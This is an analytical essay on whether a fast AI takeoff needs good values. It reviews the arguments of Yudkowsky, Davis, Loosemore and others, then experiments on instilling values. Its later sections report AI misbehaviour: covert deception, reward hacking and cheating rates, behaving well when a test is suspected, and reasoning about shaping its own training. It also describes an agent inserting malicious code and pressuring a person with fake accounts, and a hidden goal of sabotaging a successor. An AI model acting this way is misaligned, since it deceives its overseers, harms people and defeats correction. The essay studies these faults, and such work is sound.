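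It is hard to infer from the September warning whether the company scientists who signed it were acting out of commercial interest. They asked governments to consider outside auditors and limits on how fast AI is allowed to improve, which could cost their employers a great deal. But a warning that a company's product may transform the world can also attract investors.

A more basic problem is that people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But they disagreed about what AI still lacked. Many thought it was creativity, while two argued that producing ideas is easy and recognising good ones is hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, people with nearly the same forecasts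 also gave very different reasons. Some attributed the boom in data centres and company valuations to a bubble, and others to AI agents that would soon bring in enormous revenues.

Experts also disagree about the loop itself. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower the previous decade of AI progress would have been with half as much of various inputs. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort would have had one of the smallest effects. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, think progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today. If the survey respondents were right, millions of AIs doing research would add much less than the September warning suggests, unless the supply of computers grew too.

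## Whether a fast takeoff needs a wise AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether AI can do AI research and how much that would speed up progress. Critics also object that nobody knows how to give good values to the first self-improving system, so any story in which it turns out benevolent relies on magic. They may be right, but what follows depends on which of three claims they are attacking:

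1. An intelligence explosion will happen.
2. It will go well for humanity.
3. The people who start it can choose how it goes.

### An explosion without good values

The first claim requires an AI with enough research judgement to keep the loop going, but the AI doesn't need to care what happens to anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the point at which a takeoff becomes possible depends on a system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, and has "no link whatsoever" to how much it has learned about being friendly. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) adds that a harmful explosion is easier to engineer than a friendly one. People could start a harmful one by trying designs until something works, without understanding why, and faster computers make this search easier. He thought more computing power was no help at all in making an AI friendly.

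The second claim does require good values, either in the AI or in the people it reliably obeys. Obedience may be easier to achieve. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can follow instructions safely with somewhat flawed motives, as long as it rejects every option that involves going rogue. The outcome then depends on who gives the instructions.

The third claim is stronger still. An intelligence explosion might go well by luck, but nobody can deliberately bring about a good outcome without a working method for instilling values or obedience in the AI.

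A critic who says it would take magic to give an AI good values is therefore attacking the second and third claims, not the first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an explosion, and a 75% chance that the AI in it would have good values. That makes a 15% chance of a good explosion and a 5% chance of a bad one. If the critic persuades us that the chance of good values is only 10%, the figures become 2% and 18%. The chance of an explosion is still 20%, but a bad one is now more than three times as likely. The critic's argument makes an explosion less likely only if AI companies believe it and decide not to start one.

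### Is ethics one of the easier problems?

The critics' worry would be misplaced if competent AIs also had good values. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) came close to saying this in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. He called understanding human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that an AI needs this understanding to follow a story, and that Bostrom's superintelligence would need it to manipulate people, because someone who seems completely amoral manipulates others badly. Davis could not see what would be technically difficult about getting an AI that understands morality to behave morally.

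Bostrom stressed that programmers must ultimately define moral terms in machine operations. Davis replied that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. Davis also suggested that the programmers choose a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people should be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. He meant this rule only as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us.

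MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied in 2015 with several objections:

- Nobody has to solve every problem in AI before starting the loop. A blind AI could begin improving itself and work out vision later, and the same goes for an AI without ethics.
- Programmers can easily see whether an AI is getting better at vision, but people disagree about ethics, and an AI that fails at ethics may be no less powerful.
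- An AI can understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.
- If programmers tell an AI to do what Gandhi would want before it is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves and may get them wrong. If they wait until it is intelligent enough to help, they need other safeguards in the meantime.

Davis was largely right about understanding. Language models have learned a great deal about human ethics from text, and anyone can ask one which plans Gandhi would have condemned, so programmers no longer have to define such concepts by hand. But MIRI was right that understanding is the smaller part of the problem. A company can easily check whether a model can recognize that theft is wrong, but it is much harder to find out whether the model would still refuse to steal if nobody could catch it.

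Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out ethics for itself. But many respected people in 1700 approved of slavery, so if his rule relied on a group from that period, it might not rule out even the enslavement he wanted it to prevent.

One scenario Davis criticised was an AI seizing the Earth's resources, then the galaxy's, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and Alpöge's letter about the work, which Mowshowitz reprints, describes no such seizure. This is weak evidence for Davis, because Claude is not a superintelligence and could hardly have seized those resources.

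### Knowing what people meant

Someone can think an intelligence explosion is probable without accepting the best-known stories of how one might go wrong. Richard Loosemore co-wrote a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", but he dismissed those stories in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

In one of these stories, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore found this incoherent. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to overpower humanity must know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers protest that the plan is an obvious mistake, it can carry on only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond doubt, an assumption Loosemore called the "Doctrine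 of Logical Infallibility". He thought a real superintelligence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

The usual reply distinguishes goals from beliefs. A reader in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* pointed out that an AI could be humble about all its reasoning and still have no reason to doubt its goal. Suppose the goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a particular sample as closely as possible, and the programmers explain that this isn't what they meant by happiness. The AI can agree completely and continue, because what they meant isn't part of its goal. Similarly, a con artist may know exactly what his victim wants without wanting it himself.

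The same reply applies to an older dispute. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces. The AI fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of such faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face. It surely could, but knowing the difference gives it no reason to prefer real faces if the network that defines its goal classifies both as smiles.

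Loosemore's argument does work for an AI whose goal is to do what its makers meant. For that AI, the programmers' protest is evidence that it has misunderstood, and a rule to consult them before acting should stop it from rewiring their brains to make them agree. But it is difficult to give an AI this goal rather than a similar-looking one, such as making its programmers say they are satisfied.

He also blamed the frightening stories on an outdated kind of AI that manipulates logical statements. He contrasted it with systems in which many simple elements settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people were examples of the other kind. Today's language models are much closer to the second kind, which makes a literal-minded superintelligence less likely. However,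 many people understand what others want and don't care, so this kind of design doesn't guarantee good values.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalised the reply to Loosemore as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) compares this with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. On this view, an AI that wants only to make paperclips will use its intelligence to make more of them, and greater intelligence will not lead it to conclude that paperclips are pointless.

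*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong form, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak form, each combination only has to be possible in some environment. The strong form is doubtful because other agents may treat an AI better or worse depending on what it wants. If others can see that an AI wants to cheat them and refuse to trade with it, it might do better by changing its goal. But this gives the AI a reason to adopt goals its trading partners like, which may not be good goals, and only for as long as it needs those partners.

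Even the weak form refutes the claim that competence guarantees good values, but it does not show that bad values are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that most possible goals tend to lead agents to seek power. The philosophers Thorstad and Gallow have criticised the arguments for this premise, but they don't claim to have shown that it is false.

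Some defenders rely too heavily on the orthogonality thesis. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that wisdom can't simply be more intelligence, because the thesis would then be false. This will not persuade people who think wisdom comes with intelligence, because they already reject the thesis.

Some critics think a true superintelligence would reconsider its goals. The philosophers Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal, from general intelligence, which might include reflecting on whether the goal is worth having. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI needs only instrumental intelligence to maximise paperclips. To change its goal after reflection, the AI would need some standard for judging that goal. If its only standard is the number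 of paperclips, it would judge giving up the goal to be a very bad idea, because fewer paperclips would be made.

Moral truth might supply another standard. Bostrom's early paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepted that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it. If that is impossible, discovering moral truths would have some effect on what an AI wants. But the effect might be weak, and it would be absent in an AI that only predicted what people call wrong. Yudkowsky once thought that a sufficiently powerful self-improving system would be good without any special effort. In his 2004 paper, he calls this a philosophical blunder he made at sixteen and says he didn't admit there was a problem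 until he was twenty.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a more up-to-date objection. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and argues that no intelligence can do without them. There are far too many options in the world for any computer to evaluate, so an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant. Language models get this sense from human writing, along with human values. Heylighen also thinks they have no drive to preserve themselves or compete for resources, because such drives evolved in living things that had to stay alive. On his account, a language model's goals come from its users.

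Heylighen is probably right that competent AI needs many values in this broad sense, but they don't have to be moral ones. A burglar, for example, has a good sense of what is relevant in a house. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, so a model trained on it learns how bad people think too. The lack of a survival drive doesn't prevent an explosion either. If a model takes its goals from its users, a company can tell it to build a better model. Heylighen's argument is a good reason to think that today's AI starts closer to human values than a random mind would, but it doesn't show that those values would govern its behaviour once it was far more powerful.

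### What Yudkowsky proposed for a seed AI

Proponents of a fast intelligence explosion did not just assume that a seed AI would have good values. Yudkowsky worked on the problem for years, and his early proposals are a fair test of whether the argument depends on "magic" because he said where they were incomplete.

The main idea in his 2001 book is that an AI should treat its goals as guesses about what it ought to want, and its programmers' statements as evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that some goal is right, and a programmer who is right about such things 95% of the time tells it that the goal is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is right becomes

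(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

An AI that thinks its goal is probably wrong has a reason to accept correction from its programmer, whereas an AI with a fixed goal would see the programmer as an obstacle. This mechanism explains how an AI could want people to correct it.

Yudkowsky saw that treating programmers' statements as evidence would eventually stop working, because a superintelligence might predict everything they could say and learn nothing new from hearing it. By then, the AI would have to respond to the reasons behind their statements and recognise that the design of its own goal system might be mistaken. He described in detail what these abilities should do, but said less about how an AI would get them. His best suggestion was for the programmers to have philosophical conversations with the AI, which would already need to be quite good at philosophy.

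The wisdom tournaments had a similar gap, because the AI would have to be fairly trustworthy before anyone could use them to find out whether it was. Yudkowsky worried that a copy of the AI altered to have murderous instincts might escape. His solution was for the AI to imagine a "shadowself" alongside its own thoughts and watch for any sign that the shadowself was trying to influence the real world, with a second layer of safeguards in case the first failed. But he also wrote that only a mature AI should attempt such a test.

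By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed something more ambitious, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction, but not his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and the killing would horrify him if he became the person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

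The proposal gives some specific safety rules but no mechanism for its central step. The AI should demand much stronger agreement before making something happen than before preventing it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down. In the central step, the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, "does . . . something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky named this step "the dynamic" and left its design for later. He also admitted that the proposal was partly obsolete two days after he wrote it.

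By the earlier definition, that step is a magic assumption in any scenario that relies on it. Yudkowsky was open about it, though, and he thought choosing a good aim was easier than designing a framework that would pursue that aim without killing everyone.

### Keeping values through self-modification

An AI that starts with good values also has to keep them while it changes. Lenat met this problem with EURISKO in the early 1980s. One of the program's new rules quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery. Another rule recommended deleting every rule the program had invented, and that rule was among the first EURISKO deleted. Lenat solved the problem by protecting a small part of the code from changes.

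These faults also matter for the first claim, because a loop that rewards false success may stop producing real improvements. An explosion therefore needs an AI or a company that keeps trying to build better AI, though nobody needs to have good values.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work only for a while, since a maturing AI may need to improve it. But an AI usually has a reason to keep its goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists protecting the goal from change among the sub-goals that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected in almost any efficient goal-directed system. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A murderer would also refuse a pill that he knew would make him stop wanting to kill, so this tendency protects bad values as well as good ones.

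An AI that wants to keep its values may still lose them, because a change can have effects that nobody predicted. If each round of self-improvement has a 99% chance of leaving the AI's values intact, the chance that they survive is 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. For a 90% chance of surviving a million rounds, the risk in each round could be no more than about one in ten million. This assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If the AI or its makers can spot a fault and undo it, the requirement is far less strict.

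Yudkowsky proposed that an AI with good values should help build a recorder of its thoughts that its later versions can't disable. He argued that if a later version decided to hide its thoughts from the programmers, it would more likely be because of a fault in its values than for a good reason. The reasoning is convincing, but he didn't show how a less intelligent AI could build a recorder that a more intelligent one couldn't defeat.

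In the loop that companies are now building, AI would usually train a successor rather than edit itself. Like its makers, it would then have the problem of getting its values into a new system. An AI that cared about the distant future and could not solve this problem might refuse to build the successor, which would slow the explosion. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would not have this reason to refuse.

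### What speed takes away

With enough time, people can test an AI, find a fault in its values and correct it before training the next one. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 78 days. A review of that length would finish before the next generation of AI arrived if each generation took three months, but it would finish eleven generations behind if each took a week. *AI 2027* forecasts that a superintelligent AI researcher would work at 250 times the human pace of research. At that speed, 78 days would contain about 53 years of ordinary progress.

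MIRI gives the more extreme example of AI scientists who think a million times faster than people and make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. It admits that a discovery might first require building a huge particle accelerator, which would make the AI easier to monitor. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that even a superintelligence would need years to build factories and laboratories, and that a takeoff would escape existing institutions only if it happened within days or hours. So the bottlenecks that sceptics cite against a fast takeoff would also give people time to correct an AI's values if a takeoff did begin.

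Davis wanted every machine to have a hidden off switch that it could not block. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice the problem in time to use the switch, and switching off one machine would not stop copies running elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggested a "controlled ascent", in which an AI capable of a takeoff waits while its programmers catch up. He said the idea would make him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous". A controlled ascent also depends on the AI's cooperation, so it is least likely to work when the AI's values are bad.

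Extra time helps only if tests can reveal bad values. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that seeks smiles seems to work well throughout its development, because making real people smile is the best it can do until it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces itself.

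## What experiments show about giving AI good values

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal left its central step for later. AI companies needed a working method because they had products to sell, and they now have a fairly standard procedure for training values into a model. Researchers can measure how well it works on today's models, and could find evidence that it doesn't. It is much less clear whether the procedure would work for a system that was rapidly improving itself.

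### How a model gets its values

Companies build values into a language model in roughly three steps:

1. They train it to predict enormous amounts of human text, from which it learns what people mean by words such as "honest" and "cruel". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects its model to draw on human concepts by default for this reason.
2. They show it examples of good answers and give it feedback. People or other AI models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.
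3. They write down the principles that the examples and the feedback should follow.

The written principles do a lot of the work. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce artificial examples and to rank responses. One document can therefore shape a huge number of examples without people having to write each one. Some of the text itself can end up in the model. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions for the conversation. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training. (Reciting values is of course not the same as having them.)

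According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, consisted of instructions that Claude struggled to apply to new situations. The January 2026 version explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that it thinks explaining its reasons makes good values more likely.

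OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, partly to explain the reasons behind the rules. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it does not mean literal obedience. For example, a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it mentions this and lets the user correct it.

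Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what Fred would want if he knew more and were the person he wishes to be, and then to act on the answer. OpenAI allows the first part but not the second. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's models may warn someone who might regret sending an angry email, but must not treat a prediction of what the person would decide as a decision. A model that followed this rule would tell Fred that the diamond is in box B and ask which box he wants. Asking him replaces the step that Yudkowsky left unspecified. It requires no theory of volition, but someone must have time to answer, and people would have much less time in a fast takeoff.

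Mowshowitz sees a growing difference between OpenAI, whose values are still mainly rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character. OpenAI removed sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" when it retired most of its advice on style, and he objects that loving humanity is not a style. The difference would matter in an intelligence explosion. A model that faithfully serves its users is only as good as they are, within the limits OpenAI sets. A model with good character might refuse a bad order, but it might also refuse a good one by mistake.

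Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The company is looking for training methods that would help them do so.

### Reasons and rules

Anthropic's belief that reasons work better than bare rules is plausible, because a person who knows why a rule exists can usually tell when it applies to an unfamiliar case. Researchers could test this in AI by training one copy of a model on a list of rules and another on the same rules with reasons, then comparing how they behave in situations the rules don't mention.

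In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

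This is good evidence that teaching a model to reason about principles changes its behaviour, and the improvement held in more than 180 test environments, most of them quite unlike the training. It does not show whether teaching reasons works better than teaching rules, because OpenAI compared the trained models only with the same models before training. Some failures also were not caused by misunderstanding. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models sometimes cited the principles correctly and broke them anyway, and sometimes misquoted them to justify their actions.

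### Ten failures that AI can reduce

AI can already do part of the work of instilling values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), grabbing power for no good reason, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

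For each fault, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the literature. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a training method, write it up as a short paper, and train the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, measuring how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

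(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest 40% of the time and training raised this to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, so a method that did very well on one test still scored zero if it brought no improvement on another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

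The best methods reduced all ten faults. Each fault also had a test that the agents never saw, and on these tests the top-scoring method always beat the untrained model. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in an audit in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But such attempts are cheap. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five costs at most $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the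 training chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Starting the agents with a researcher's idea made no difference to how well they did. In *TASTE*, AI models had trouble recognising the better of two safety proposals, but these agents didn't need that skill because they could try both within an hour or so. Wherever tests are this quick, agents can try out ideas instead of judging them in advance.

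The agents also succeeded even though the rules forbade imitating a stronger model. Most of their methods trained the small model on its own answers. This is encouraging because the most advanced model at any point in an intelligence explosion would have no stronger model to imitate.

All of this depends on someone having already identified the fault and written good tests for it. When agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work toward when a fault is new or very rare, and that some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days. If so, one attempt could take days instead of half an hour, and improvements in values might fall behind improvements in ability.

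### How bad behaviour spreads

Training can also change much more than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

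In another version, the users asked for insecure code because they were teaching a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model did not become generally malicious, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. A likely explanation is that the model learned what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably unpleasant in other ways too. If that is right, Anthropic could train a model to be considerate in a few thousand situations, and this might make it considerate in others.

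Cheating spreads in a similar way. When a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated when this required it to do serious harm and evade oversight. In another experiment, researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks of the kind that companies use to train their products. The model began to cheat, and its behaviour got worse on all six of their measures of misalignment.

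This is a particular problem for an intelligence explosion because AI improves fastest at verifiable tasks, and training on these tasks rewards the model for passing the check, whether or not it has done the work. The training that makes the next model more capable may therefore also make its values worse, unless the company first finds and closes the loopholes in the checks.

Improving an AI's understanding would not fix this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models that cheated on METR's tasks showed they knew users wouldn't want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked. These models are a clear example of the difficulty of getting an AI that understands morality to behave morally. Davis could see no technical difficulty in doing this.

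The security company Gray Swan has published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All of these are recent models from major companies, so capable AI evidently does not have to cheat often.

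Even the lowest rate may be too high. Gray Swan says that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes it as saying that companies should aim for a rate "very close to 0%". At 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent opportunities, and an AI that ran a company's research would meet far more than a hundred.

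The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time in CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was by far the best result, with the next-best model cheating 39% of the time. Gray Swan, by contrast, ranked four OpenAI models above Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different OpenAI models, but Opus 5.5's rate also differs nearly threefold between the tests. We can't treat either rate as a measure of how honest the model is in general.

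### Models that suspect a test

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, but 0.3% of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is about 1.3%. If a later version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. The company would see a threefold improvement, although the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

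Similarly, in the experiment with o3 and o4-mini, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning after the training that they might be in a test. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement from 13% to 0.4% was therefore probably due to the models behaving better because they suspected a test. The published results don't show how large that part was.

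A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal state into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes that state in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description, and training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions.

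Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 in an invented scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about a test, but the translation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the translations showed signs that the model recognized a test more than 5% of the time in ten of sixteen evaluations, though the model rarely mentioned it. The translations can be wrong, so these figures are estimates. This test can't show whether Claude would also have refused in a real case.

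Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse. According to OpenAI, a model may correctly recognise a test of its values but wrongly conclude that the testers reward following every instruction, including dangerous ones. OpenAI also found that after a lot of training to improve a model's abilities, it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

Some models also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this in transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that if it did something wrong now, training might make it more likely to do the same later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that it came from the model's habit, during earlier training, of working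 out what would earn a reward.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. Gandhi refuses the murder pill for a similar reason, as does the murderer who refuses the opposite pill. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, keep its goals, and act on them later. The transcripts show that a current model can come up with this reasoning without help, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 affected its own training in this way, or that it would have succeeded if it had tried.

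### Measuring wisdom

Most of these tests check for particular kinds of bad behaviour, but wisdom also includes coping well with problems that have no clear answer. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, Samuel Johnson and colleagues argue that coping well depends on strategies such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's perspectives. Researchers can test these strategies separately.

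Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested the first of them in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which includes questions that have no known answer or leave out necessary information. They found that training a model to reason step by step made it worse at declining to answer such questions, even though this training greatly improves its mathematics. Making a model more capable therefore doesn't automatically make it humbler. But humility seems to be trainable, since concealing uncertainty was one of the ten faults that the automated researchers reduced.

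The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured behavior closer to self-deception. In August 2026 it found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a test, and had created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. The institute then repeatedly put the model back at that point with a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked, the model agreed that attacking would be harmful, then attacked anyway, often justifying this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

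Mythos 5 took real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. Honest errors would probably go both ways, so this is good evidence that the model's reasoning favoured whatever let it finish the task. It made this mistake more often than less capable models from the same company, which counts against the idea that wisdom comes with intelligence. OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. A model that followed this rule could not justify its actions by claiming that the target was simulated.

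These tests can catch an AI that is overconfident or fools itself. It is harder to test whether an AI would decide well on questions where experts disagree, because there is no agreed answer to grade it against. The people running an intelligence explosion would face many such questions, including how fast to let it proceed.

### Passing values to a successor

In an intelligence explosion, each AI would have to pass its values on to a more capable one. In the closest experiment to this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the values of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

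This is an impressive result for so little data, but the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score used to judge its success. People also chose the faults, designed the audit and checked the results, and the experiment covered only one handover.

Other results suggest that values could wear away over several generations. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model against deception, then gave it more training aimed only at performance. Covert actions increased again, and the model referred to the principles less often. In another experiment, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. Later training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. Every generation in an explosion would go through extensive training for ability, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains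 would survive it.

An AI that trains its successor might also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. For much of alignment research, there is no clear way to score the results, so both people and AI could overlook the same systematic error and confidently approve a successor with bad values. An AI might also cheat deliberately. In the study of the ten faults, the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

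None of these experiments follows values through many generations of models in quick succession. Researchers could start with small models, giving one a set of values, having it write the training data for the next, adding some training for ability, and repeating this without correcting anything. At half an hour of training per round, a hundred rounds would take about 50 hours. If the values disappeared after ten rounds, anyone who expected them to survive a fast takeoff would have to explain what would be different. If they lasted for a hundred, that would be encouraging but much weaker evidence, because small models are unlikely to recognise that they are being tested or to reason about their own training.
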